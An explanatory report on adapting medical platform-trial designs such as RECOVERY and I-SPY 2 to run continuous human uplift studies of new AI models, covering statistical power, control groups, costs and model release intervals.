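# Adaptive platform trials as a model for continuously evaluating new AI models

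## What human uplift studies and platform trials are

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Usually the researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from another, and compare the results. Companies and governments run these studies to learn about benefits, such as better office work, and dangers, such as whether a model would help an untrained person do something harmful. A platform trial, a design from medicine, tests several treatments against one shared control group under a standing protocol, and treatments can enter and leave while the trial runs. The design suits diseases for which new candidate drugs keep arriving, as new AI models do.

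A developer about to release a model, or a government deciding how much to worry about it, wants to know what this model adds to a person's abilities, but the finished studies concern older models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The trial ran from June to August 2025, the paper came out the following February, and the two groups completed the core tasks at about the same low rate. Nine months later Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. So the trial's result may well be right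 for the models it tested but a poor guide to the ones people use now.

The wider literature on language models has the same problem. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluate such models. Of those from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Slow journals explain only part of this. Of the journal articles whose model had been superseded by publication, about four in five were already out of date when the journal received them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, found that the median paper's models trailed the best public model even when they were tested.

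In medicine, randomized trials appear to study the most outdated models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that the median randomized trial studied a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. About 62% of the trials studied a model family that its developer had discontinued, and trials of families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study. This suggests that the slowness of trials doesn't explain the lag, but the evidence is weak because only 22 trials studied families still in development. The finding led Bin Tareaf and colleagues to propose trials in which the model is a replaceable component, which is close to what a platform trial offers.

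### The vocabulary, with an invented study

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model helps people find the errors in a broken spreadsheet. It recruits 200 office workers, and a computer randomly assigns each one to one of two groups, called arms. The control arm may use internet search, while the other arm may use both internet search and the model.

Assigning participants to arms by lot is called randomization, and most of the study's credibility depends on it. If people chose their own arm, those already good with computers might choose the AI, and the institute would mistake their skill for the model's help. Randomization spreads skill, motivation and every other trait, measured or not, across the arms, so that only chance differences remain.

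At the end, 45 of the 100 people with the model have found all the errors, against 30 of the 100 controls. The effect estimate is the difference, 15 percentage points. Another 200 workers would have produced a somewhat different number, so the institute adds a 95% confidence interval. For two proportions the usual approximation is the difference plus or minus

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.13,

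which gives an interval from about 2 to 28 points. If the institute repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals it computed in this way would contain the true difference. This one excludes zero, so the institute calls the result statistically significant and reports that the model helps.

A study's result can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm (a type I error) is a finding of uplift where there is none, for example because chance put the better spreadsheet users in the AI arm. By convention, researchers set their threshold so that a useless model would produce a significant difference in 5% of studies. A miss (a type II error) is a failure to find uplift that exists. Power is the probability of detecting a true uplift of a given size. If the true success rates are 30% and 45%, a study with 100 people per arm has power of only about 60%. To reach the usual 80%, the institute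 would need about 160 people per arm, and detecting an uplift half as large would take roughly four times as many. Misses are the greater concern for a government worried about misuse, while a company using the study to advertise a productivity tool should worry more about false alarms.

Real studies are often small. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run human uplift studies. The median sample among the studies the experts discussed was 110 people. A study that split 110 people evenly into two arms would detect the invented 15-point uplift less than 40% of the time.

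The laboratory trial had too little statistical power to settle whether AI models helped. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was no uplift. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, though the range of uncertainty also included no improvement.

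In drug trials, patients can take a placebo without knowing it. Human uplift studies mostly lack this protection because people know when they are chatting with an AI model. What they expect of AI may change how they work, and the measured effect includes any such change. Researchers can still hide who had the model from the people who score the results, as Hong and colleagues did.

### Uplift is a difference from something

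Uplift is the difference in performance between people given an AI model and a stated comparison group. The last four words of that definition matter a good deal. Let the institute run its spreadsheet study with four arms, and suppose these are the true success rates:

| What participants may use | Success rate | Uplift of the new model over this arm |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 10% | 35 points |
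| Internet search | 30% | 15 points |
| Internet search and last year's model | 40% | 5 points |
| Internet search and the new model | 45% | – |

The new model's uplift is 35, 15 or 5 points depending on the comparison, and all three figures are correct. The 15-point uplift over internet search measures what AI adds to the resources that people already had. The 5-point uplift over last year's model measures what this release changes for someone who already uses AI. A developer that reports only the 5-point figure can mislead without stating anything false, because four successive models that each add 5 points look like minor releases but together add 20 points. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

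Published studies differ in what they compare AI-assisted people with, and that choice can change the result from a large gain to a loss. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed. However, they often did worse than the models working alone.

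Other studies use an earlier model as the comparison. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an independent evaluation group, randomly assigned people to work on a programming task for eight hours with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because this figure compares two models, it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI.

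The apparent size of an uplift also depends on whether it is expressed as an absolute or a relative change. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports an uplift of 18 percentage points for novices on its easiest task. That could mean a rise from 2% to 20%, a tenfold increase, or from 60% to 78%, a 30% increase. The choice of outcome can matter too. When the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied ordinary work tasks, people with AI scored 25% more points than controls, but the time they took did not differ significantly.

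Paskov and colleagues distinguish control conditions from baselines. A control condition is the comparison group inside a study, and it allows a causal claim. A baseline is the reference point that lets readers compare results across studies or over time. Control conditions in the studies they discussed ranged from basic internet search to help from human experts. Choosing a control condition is harder once nearly everyone works with AI.

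### From a two-arm trial to a platform

In its original form, the spreadsheet study is a two-arm trial that answers one question about one model and then ends. When the next model comes out, the institute has to start again with a new protocol and new participants. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions for models, can be rerun without recruiting anyone.

A fixed multi-arm trial improves on this a little. The institute could test three models at once against a single control group. Medical researchers call this an umbrella trial when all the arms start together under a common protocol. Some multi-arm trials also drop weak arms during the trial. But the list of candidates is fixed on the first day, so a model released in the fourth month has to wait for another trial.

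Draft guidance from the US drug regulator, *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (FDA, 2026), defines a platform trial as one that evaluates multiple drugs "in an ongoing manner", with drugs entering or leaving. The master protocol, a set of rules common to the whole trial, makes this workable. In medicine, each new treatment joins through an appendix to those rules, as *Randomization in the age of platform trials* (Kuznetsova, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes. For an uplift platform, the master protocol would specify whom to recruit, which tasks to set, how to score them and what the control group may use. A short appendix would then name the new model and its exact configuration.

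A multi-arm trial can become a platform trial. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, began in 2005 as a multi-arm trial, and its investigators made it a platform by adding treatments between 2011 and 2018. According to Kuznetsova and colleagues, it randomized almost 12,000 people over 18 years and tested 11 treatments. Other well-known platform trials include RECOVERY, for COVID-19, and I-SPY 2, for breast cancer.

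The word "adaptive" in "adaptive platform trial" describes a separate feature from "platform". *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical trials, defines an adaptive design as one that uses the data accumulating in a trial to modify that trial in ways its designers planned beforehand. Trials usually do this through interim analyses, which are planned looks at the data before an arm is complete, with rules for stopping or continuing that arm. Mahar, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Platform trials*, give an example in which investigators drop one treatment at the second interim analysis because it looks ineffective, and add two others over time. At the eighth analysis, one of the added treatments has beaten the control, so it becomes the new control.

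If the institute tested a useless model at the usual 5% threshold both halfway through the trial and at the end, the chance of a false alarm would rise to about 8%. Adaptive trials therefore need stricter thresholds at each test.

A platform trial doesn't need these adaptations. Mahar and colleagues point out that it can recruit a preset number of people to each arm. When a new arm opens because a company has released a new model, the change isn't a response to trial data either. Keeping uplift evidence current therefore depends on being able to add arms, though adaptation may help an arm finish sooner or with fewer people.

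### A timeline with three models

A hypothetical uplift platform recruits from January through December. Its control group, which has internet search only, takes ten participants a month, or 120 over the year. The platform tests three models, each in its own arm that takes ten participants a month for six months, or 60 in all. Model A's arm recruits from January through June, Model B's from April through September, and Model C's from July through December.

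| Months | Open arms | New controls | Their status for model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Control, A | 30 | Non-concurrent |
| April–June | Control, A, B | 30 | Non-concurrent |
| July–September | Control, B, C | 30 | Concurrent |
| October–December | Control, C | 30 | Concurrent |

Concurrent controls are control participants randomized while a given arm was open. For model C, these are the 60 people who joined the control group from July onwards. Non-concurrent controls are those randomized before the arm opened, here the 60 who joined from January to June. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* that only concurrent controls had some chance of being assigned to the experimental arm. A control participant who joined in August could have been assigned to model C, which was not yet in the trial in May.

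*Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* makes explicit that controls are concurrent or non-concurrent only in relation to a particular arm. The 30 controls from April to June are concurrent for models A and B and non-concurrent for model C. Eligibility can also matter, because the FDA wants the main comparison to include only controls who were eligible for the treatment at the time. If one test site could not offer model C, its controls from August would be left out of the main comparison for model C, even though they joined while that arm was open.

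Non-concurrent controls are better than historical controls from another study because they were randomly assigned under the same master protocol. But they can bias the comparison if there is a time trend, a change in outcomes over time that the arm under test does not cause. For example, people may get better at the task, or search engines may improve. Suppose 25% of controls succeed in the first half of the year and 35% in the second, while 45% of participants given model C in the second half succeed. Model C has an uplift of 10 points against its concurrent controls, but appears to have 15 against all 120 controls, whose average is 30%. Doubling the control group this way narrows the 95% confidence interval only from about 17 points on either side of the estimate to about 15.

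## How RECOVERY and I-SPY 2 add, judge and drop treatments

RECOVERY and I-SPY 2 both kept a control group open while adding and dropping treatments. RECOVERY tested whether available drugs could keep hospitalized COVID-19 patients alive, and it enrolled enough patients in each comparison to change how doctors treated the disease. I-SPY 2 tested experimental breast cancer drugs on small groups of patients to find which were worth testing in a larger trial. An uplift platform could follow either plan, and the choice would affect how soon it produces an answer and how reliable that answer is.

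### RECOVERY

The University of Oxford ran RECOVERY through 176 National Health Service organizations in the United Kingdom. Hospitals could enroll nearly anyone they had admitted with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021, *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*). The main exception was patients whose doctors thought their medical history would make taking part dangerous. Pregnant women could join, and in May 2020 the investigators removed the minimum age of 18.

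For each patient, hospital staff filled in an online form with basic details, such as age and breathing support, and listed which of RECOVERY's drugs were available at the hospital and suitable for the patient. A drug was unsuitable if the doctor thought it clearly necessary or clearly unsafe for that patient. A computer then chose at random among the listed drugs and usual care, which was the control. Usual care had twice the weight of any single drug (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*), so a patient with two drugs on the list had a 50% chance of usual care and a 25% chance of each drug. As in most uplift studies, participants knew which arm they were in, and so did the hospital staff.

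Because of these lists, the investigators left a third of the 11,197 patients RECOVERY recruited while the hydroxychloroquine arm was open out of that comparison, including those who received usual care. These patients could not receive the drug, mostly because the doctor judged it unsuitable and sometimes because the hospital had none. The same rule would help an uplift platform if one of its test sites could not offer a particular model. The platform would leave that site out of the model's comparison to avoid distorting it, and the site could keep testing the other models.

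The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Staff completed a single follow-up form when the patient went home, died or reached day 28, and the investigators took further information from routine health records. They had complete information on the main outcomes for 99.9% of participants.

According to an article in The BMJ, RECOVERY's organizers chose drugs that they had reason to think might work and that had a known safety profile and sufficient supply. An early protocol had four treatment arms: lopinavir–ritonavir, interferon beta, low-dose corticosteroids and hydroxychloroquine. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* reports that an amended version replaced interferon beta with the antibiotic azithromycin. By the time the final dexamethasone report appeared in February 2021, the investigators had stopped assigning patients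 to six treatments and were testing others, including aspirin and an antibody combination.

An independent data monitoring committee reviewed the results about every two weeks to decide whether the evidence on deaths was strong and precise enough to affect national and global treatment. Unless the committee decided that it was, the investigators were not to be told the interim results. This left a good deal to the committee's judgment, but it kept the investigators from reacting to early swings in the data.

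The dexamethasone arm closed because it had enough patients. When the trial began, nobody knew how many it would need. The steering committee, which had not seen the results, later calculated that 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care would give at least 90% power to detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 16%, even with a false-alarm threshold of 1%. The arm passed 2,000 patients and closed on June 8, 2020. Eight days later, and 89 days after the first patient joined the trial, the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) announced the result.

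| Patients | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (2,104 and 4,321) | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| No breathing support | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |

The drug's benefit averaged about three percentage points, but it was twelve points for patients on ventilators, and the drug may have harmed those who needed no oxygen. The effect of AI models may well differ in the same way between novices and experts. RECOVERY could detect this pattern because its comparison included thousands of patients, but an uplift study of the usual size would be very unlikely to detect it.

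Oxford published the preliminary figures before the most recent patients had reached day 28, but the rate ratio for ventilated patients moved only from 0.65 to 0.64 in the final report. By chance, the dexamethasone group was 1.1 years older on average than the control group, so the investigators adjusted for age, although their original analysis plan had not included this. Randomization left a noticeable imbalance even among more than 6,000 people, so researchers running small uplift studies should expect larger ones and state beforehand which traits they will adjust for.

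On June 4, 2020, the British drug regulator asked RECOVERY's monitoring committee to review the data again. The committee recommended that the chief investigators see the results for the hydroxychloroquine arm, and they closed the arm the next day. In the final count, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care (rate ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23).

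Horby and colleagues could reasonably conclude that the drug didn't reduce deaths, because the favorable end of that interval is a reduction of only 3%. RECOVERY ruled out a useful benefit, which the much smaller laboratory trial of AI models and novices could not do. To show that a model gives no meaningful help with a dangerous task, a developer needs a result like the one for hydroxychloroquine.

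### I-SPY 2

I-SPY 2 gave drugs to women with early but high-risk breast cancer in the months before surgery. *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*, a report on two of its arms, describes the rules. Doctors first tested each tumor for hormone receptors, a protein called HER2 and a pattern of gene activity. Each test sorted tumors into two groups, making eight subtypes. A computer then assigned 20% of patients to a control arm that received standard treatment and the rest to experimental arms, with higher odds for the arms that had done best so far in tumors like the patient's.

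The main outcome was pathological complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remained in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery. This takes months to measure, whereas survival can take years. Patients who withdrew, skipped surgery or switched to another treatment counted as non-responders, so losing patients who were doing badly couldn't raise an arm's response rate. *Multi-platform biomarkers of response to an immune checkpoint inhibitor* adds that the trial's software also used MRI scans from weeks 3 and 12, so it could change the odds of assigning patients to an arm before that arm's first patients had reached surgery.

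Shifting the odds has an ethical purpose. Berry, a statistician who helped design I-SPY 2, holds in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025) that treating patients in a trial well matters as much as treating those who fall ill afterwards. He illustrates the gain with two treatments whose success rates are unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If doctors ignore earlier results when they assign patients, half the patients will recover on average. The best strategy that uses those results raises the average to 56% in a trial of four patients and 65% in a trial of 100.

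This argument is weak for uplift studies, because a participant who spends an afternoon with the weaker of two models loses almost nothing. The statistical drawbacks would remain. Griessbach, Schönenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics, Progression, and Output of Randomized Platform Trials*, warn that response adaptive randomisation may produce more false alarms and typically requires a larger sample. The method also makes a trial harder for outsiders to check. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, a review of trials that used it, found that only three of 27 sets of platform trial results clearly reported how the odds of being assigned to each treatment had changed over time. RECOVERY's fixed ratios seem the better default for testing AI models.

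I-SPY 2 also had a distinctive rule for when a drug had done well enough to leave. A drug "graduated" when, in at least one of ten groups of tumors defined by the same tests, it had at least an 85% predicted chance of beating the control in an imagined later trial of 300 patients, half of them on the drug. Recruitment to the arm stopped at graduation or at a preset maximum number of patients, so nobody knew in advance how large an arm would be.

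The prediction is Bayesian. The statistical model weights a range of plausible response rates for each arm by how likely they are, and updates the weights as results come in. It then calculates how often a 300-patient trial would succeed across that range.

One treatment that graduated was the drug veliparib combined with carboplatin, an older chemotherapy drug. *Adaptive Randomization of Veliparib–Carboplatin Treatment in Breast Cancer* (Rugo, Olopade and colleagues, 2016), summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, compared 72 patients on the combination with 44 in the control group. In triple-negative cancer, which lacks both hormone receptors and HER2, the estimated response rates were 51% with the combination and 26% in the control group, and the predicted chance of success in the later trial was 88%. If the true rates had been exactly 51% and 26%, a 300-patient trial would have found a significant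 difference more than 99% of the time. The prediction was lower because the rates were uncertain with so few patients. The control rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 43%.

A later trial gave three groups of patients standard chemotherapy with both veliparib and carboplatin, with carboplatin only, or with neither. *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination* reports complete responses in 53% of patients who received both drugs and 58% of those who received carboplatin without veliparib, so veliparib apparently added nothing. I-SPY 2 could not have shown this because it compared the two drugs together with standard treatment and never tested carboplatin separately. An uplift trial has the same problem if it introduces a new model together with a new search tool and the controls have neither. The trial then measures the combined effect of the model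 and the tool, and readers may wrongly credit the model alone.

A drug also tends to graduate when chance has made its results look better, because recruitment stops as soon as they look good enough. Neratinib graduated, but *Adaptive randomization of neratinib in early breast cancer (2016)* gives its final predicted chance of success as 79%, below the 85% threshold. *Recent advances in neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* lists the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab among the graduates whose benefit was later confirmed by a phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually precedes approval. I-SPY 2 had tested it on just 69 patients against 180 controls, some of whom had joined before its arm opened.

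A graduation rule would make sense as a filter for AI models. A small arm could show that a model probably gives substantial uplift and should go on to a larger study. But when the worry is misuse, requiring an 85% chance of success before further study would miss too many models that give such uplift, so the threshold should be much lower.

### Where the speed came from

RECOVERY was fast mainly because it recruited so many people. It enrolled 11,303 patients in its first 82 days, or about 138 a day. The hospitals were already treating these patients, the entry criteria excluded few of them, and the paperwork was light enough for busy staff. Each patient's outcome was known within 28 days, so the investigators could announce a result soon after closing an arm.

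I-SPY 2 recruited slowly by comparison. According to the dates in *Diffusion-Weighted MRI for Predicting Pathologic Complete Response in Neoadjuvant Immunotherapy*, the pembrolizumab arm took more than 11 months to enroll its 69 patients. The trial saved time by requiring less evidence. It used an early outcome, looked for large effects and left the final test of a treatment to a separate trial run by others.

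Much of this would transfer to uplift studies. Any organizer can set up a standing network of test sites, use a brief entry form and keep eligibility broad, and a task that lasts a day yields its outcome sooner than either medical trial did. RECOVERY's supply of participants, however, came from the pandemic. Thousands of people with the same disease were arriving at hospitals in one public health service, and doctors had no proven drug to reduce deaths. Uplift researchers have to find their participants, and the dexamethasone comparison alone used 58 times as many people as the median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues. They also cannot collect results from routine records, as RECOVERY did for deaths, because someone has to score the work.

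I-SPY 2 depended on two features of cancer medicine. Patients were already going to have surgery, which showed clearly whether the drug had worked, and tumor tests identified in advance the groups in which a drug might work best. An uplift platform would need a short task whose results predict performance on the longer task that people care about. Researchers would have to establish that link before using the short task as a filter.

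### How platform trials have done in general

Famous platform trials are a poor guide to what usually happens in platform trials. Griessbach and colleagues searched databases and trial registries up to July 2022 and found 127 randomized platform trials with 823 arms in total. Of these trials, 45% studied cancer and 35% studied COVID-19. Across all 127, 38 started in 2020 and 25 in 2021.

Only 58% of the trials had added an arm so far, while 62% had dropped one, and 21% had done neither despite planning to. The median trial began with three arms and had five in total. The final counts of added and dropped arms will be higher, since two-thirds of the trials were still running. Even so, a platform that never adds an arm has built in flexibility it didn't use. A platform for AI models is unlikely to run short of candidates, but it could lack money or access to the models.

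Of the 353 arms that had closed, organizers had stopped only five (1.4%) because of recruitment problems. The usual rate for ordinary randomized trials is 10–15%, according to the review, though the pandemic probably lowered the platforms' rate. About 54% of the closed arms had reached their target size, and organizers had stopped another 16% because the treatment looked unlikely to work.

Publication was much slower than RECOVERY's example suggests. Full results were available for only 48% of closed arms, or 65% counting abstracts and press releases. Where investigators did publish in full, the median delay after the end of follow-up was 227 days, with 195 days for COVID-19 trials and about 555 days (18 months) for the rest. The typical delay must be longer, because these medians exclude arms whose full results had not appeared. Some of the missing results will have come out later, but an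 18-month wait would defeat the purpose of a platform meant to keep up with new AI models. Opening an arm quickly is of little use unless the organizers also commit to a date for publishing its results.

The reports that did exist often omitted information readers need to judge them. In 48% of the trials, Griessbach and colleagues could not tell whether the analysis would include non-concurrent controls. Testing several arms raises the chance of at least one false alarm, but in 77% of the trials they found no statement about whether the investigators had corrected for this. For 19 of the 85 trials that had added or dropped an arm, the registry entry had not been updated to show the change. This omission would be serious in uplift studies, because a developer could quietly withdraw a model with embarrassing early results. A public register of every arm that opens, and the reason each one closes,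 would make that harder.

### What a platform costs to set up

Park, Sharif and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed cost estimates in *Economic Evaluation of Cost and Time Required for a Platform Trial*. They asked platform trial specialists how much each stage costs and how long it takes, then used the answers in simulations modeled on STAMPEDE, the prostate cancer trial. Only 16 of the 146 people they contacted completed the survey, so the figures are informed guesses.

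| | Two-arm trial | Platform trial |
|---|---|---|
| Average set-up cost | $1.09 million | $2.24 million |
| Average set-up time | 0.65 years | 1.31 years |
| Adding a treatment later | Requires a new trial | About $76,000 and 3 months |

Counting only set-up costs, the platform is slightly more expensive than two separate trials and clearly cheaper than three. When Park and colleagues included the cost of running the trials, ten two-arm trials cost 57.5% more than one platform that tested the same ten treatments. Their finding that the separate trials would take about four times as long reflects total effort rather than the wait for results, because it adds together the lengths of trials that would have run side by side.

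An uplift platform might not face such a large difference in set-up cost. The simulated platform had 120 hospitals and the two-arm trial only 50, and each hospital costs money to prepare. Without the hospitals, the experts' estimates for writing the protocol, obtaining approvals and building the database add up to about $370,000 for a platform, roughly a fifth more than the $307,000 for a two-arm trial. The difference in set-up time doesn't shrink in the same way, because the experts expected the protocol alone to take almost nine months for a platform, compared with four for a two-arm trial. RECOVERY enrolled its first patient in the same month that Oxford established it, but an emergency sped up its set-up, and few trials can expect that.

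*Barriers and Facilitators of Platform Trials* (McLennan, Griessbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 40 people who had run platform trials. Of those who answered the question, 89% said that a platform takes longer to plan than a traditional trial. But 54% thought that adding a comparison took less time than planning a separate trial, while 22% thought it took more. They disagreed on whether platforms cost more or less overall. All the trials they represented had public or other non-industry funding, so the survey is of little use to a company that would pay for its own platform.

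Respondents told McLennan and colleagues that their problems were mostly with institutions that expect a trial to end. Grants usually covered a single project, insurers wanted an end date, and some national regulators treated each new arm as a new trial. Each drug company also had its own contract to negotiate, as AI developers presumably would. Staff became exhausted too, and one respondent explained, "With a trial like this, there's never that downtime."

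Shared templates can save some of the work of starting a platform. *Developing generic templates to shape the future* (Gidh-Jain, Parke and colleagues, 2024) describes templates that a European partnership of 36 organizations developed over three and a half years for the master protocol, the appendix for each treatment and the statistical plan. The master protocol template also provides for a committee, including independent experts, that advises on which treatments should enter. The templates are free to use, but they assume a drug trial, so the organizers of an uplift platform would have to write their own rules for identifying a model and for scoring what people do with it.

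## How release intervals compare with the length of an uplift trial

Even a platform that started quickly and published on a fixed date would produce outdated evidence if developers replaced their models before participants could finish the task. Anthropic's release dates give a fair idea of how often that would happen. They are easy to establish because the company publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each new model.

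### Anthropic's releases in 2026

The table below covers Anthropic's Opus, Fable and Mythos models. It leaves out Sonnet and Haiku models because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 ranks that model below the Opus and Mythos classes, and Haiku models are smaller still. A Fable and a Mythos model with the same number count as one release because *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the first such pair as identical except that Fable, the public version, limits what users can do.

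| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | – |
| Mythos Preview (limited access) | April 7 | 61 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 9 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 42 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | 12 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 45 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 39 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Less than 30 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | 40 to 68 |

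Most of these dates come from title pages, such as that of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The date for Opus 4.6 comes from the launch post in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic introduces the Claude Opus 4.6 model* (2026), and the date for Opus 4.7 comes from All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. The date for Fable 5.2 is that of Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic (2026) gives only the month for Opus 5.5.

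The gaps between releases vary a lot. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 12 days after Opus 4.8, while people without access to Mythos Preview waited ten weeks for the successor to Opus 4.6. The average gap across all nine releases is 35 days, or 40 days without Mythos Preview. The median is about 40 days, whichever day in September Opus 5.5 came out. Six weeks is therefore a reasonable round figure for the typical gap.

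Some of these releases added little to what Anthropic's models could already do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 finds it no more capable overall than Fable 5. Researchers concerned with misuse might reasonably skip such models and wait for real advances. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would qualify, since Anthropic says they have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Fable 5.2 would also qualify, since *Claude Fable 5.2* describes it as Anthropic's most capable model for technical work.

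If only Opus 4.6 and the four Mythos releases count, the average gap is 69 days, or about ten weeks. This probably overstates the gap because it leaves out Opus 5.5, which Anthropic introduced as its "new leading model". A platform that also tested models from OpenAI and Google would have new candidates more often than either figure suggests.

### Two trials and the models they missed

Hong and colleagues ran their trial of novices in a single laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All took a four-hour course in using AI models before randomization. They could then attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, where they worked on five tasks without help from staff. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence.

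Firewalls blocked the control group from AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. At the start these included Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, in the seventh week, and Hong and colleagues added it. They added Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The result therefore covers a changing set of models, the newest of which were available only briefly.

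Both groups did badly on the full core sequence, but the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was on one core task, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was wider and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But randomization protects this comparison less, because different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group.

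The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At the success rate observed among controls, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Investigators running a platform trial could make the same mistake in the first arm, but they would then know the control group's real success rate and could enlarge later arms.

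Participants took eight weeks to do the tasks, and the result became public almost 26 weeks later. That delay is close to the median of 195 days for COVID-19 platform trials in the review by Griessbach and colleagues. Part of it may have been due to an outside advisory board, which had to assess the risks of publishing the result and authorize its release.

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices working on biology tasks at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered most of the questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. The time limit was 1.5 hours for about 80% of the tasks and 13 hours for the longest. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues added Opus 4 when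 it came out halfway through data collection, but only 11% of participants used it.

People with AI models did better than controls on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it somewhat overstates the rise in accuracy, from about 5% to just over 17%. The exception was the longest task, where controls averaged 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key published paper for that task, and they suspect this removed much of the models' potential benefit. The overall result depends heavily on the ten people who answered most of the questions.

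| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time on task | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Data collection | June 26 to August 22, 2025 | Around May 2025 |
| Publication | February 18, 2026 | February 2026 |
| Newer Anthropic models by the end of that month | At least 4 | At least 5 |

Four models were too new for the laboratory trial: Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The AI Track's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.5* dates the first two to September and October 2025, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 is from that November. The computer-based study also missed Opus 4.1. Other developers had released newer models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 compares it with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, neither of which was in either study. Uplift studies can be quicker. METR's trial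 of experienced programmers tested early-2025 tools and came out in July 2025.

### Why nobody can simply rerun the study

Experts told Paskov and colleagues that a finished study is hard to extend to another model because doing so requires new participants. One expert said reviewers ask why a study did not try some other model, but "it's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." As a result, it is often infeasible to compare model versions directly.

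Paskov and colleagues add that a rigorous study of a long task may take months or years from design to completion. Both the model and the research question can change in that time. These conclusions come mostly from people outside the AI companies. The interviewers approached 53 experts, and of the 16 who took part, only one worked at an AI company. Companies' internal trials may well be faster, since their staff can use a model before the public can.

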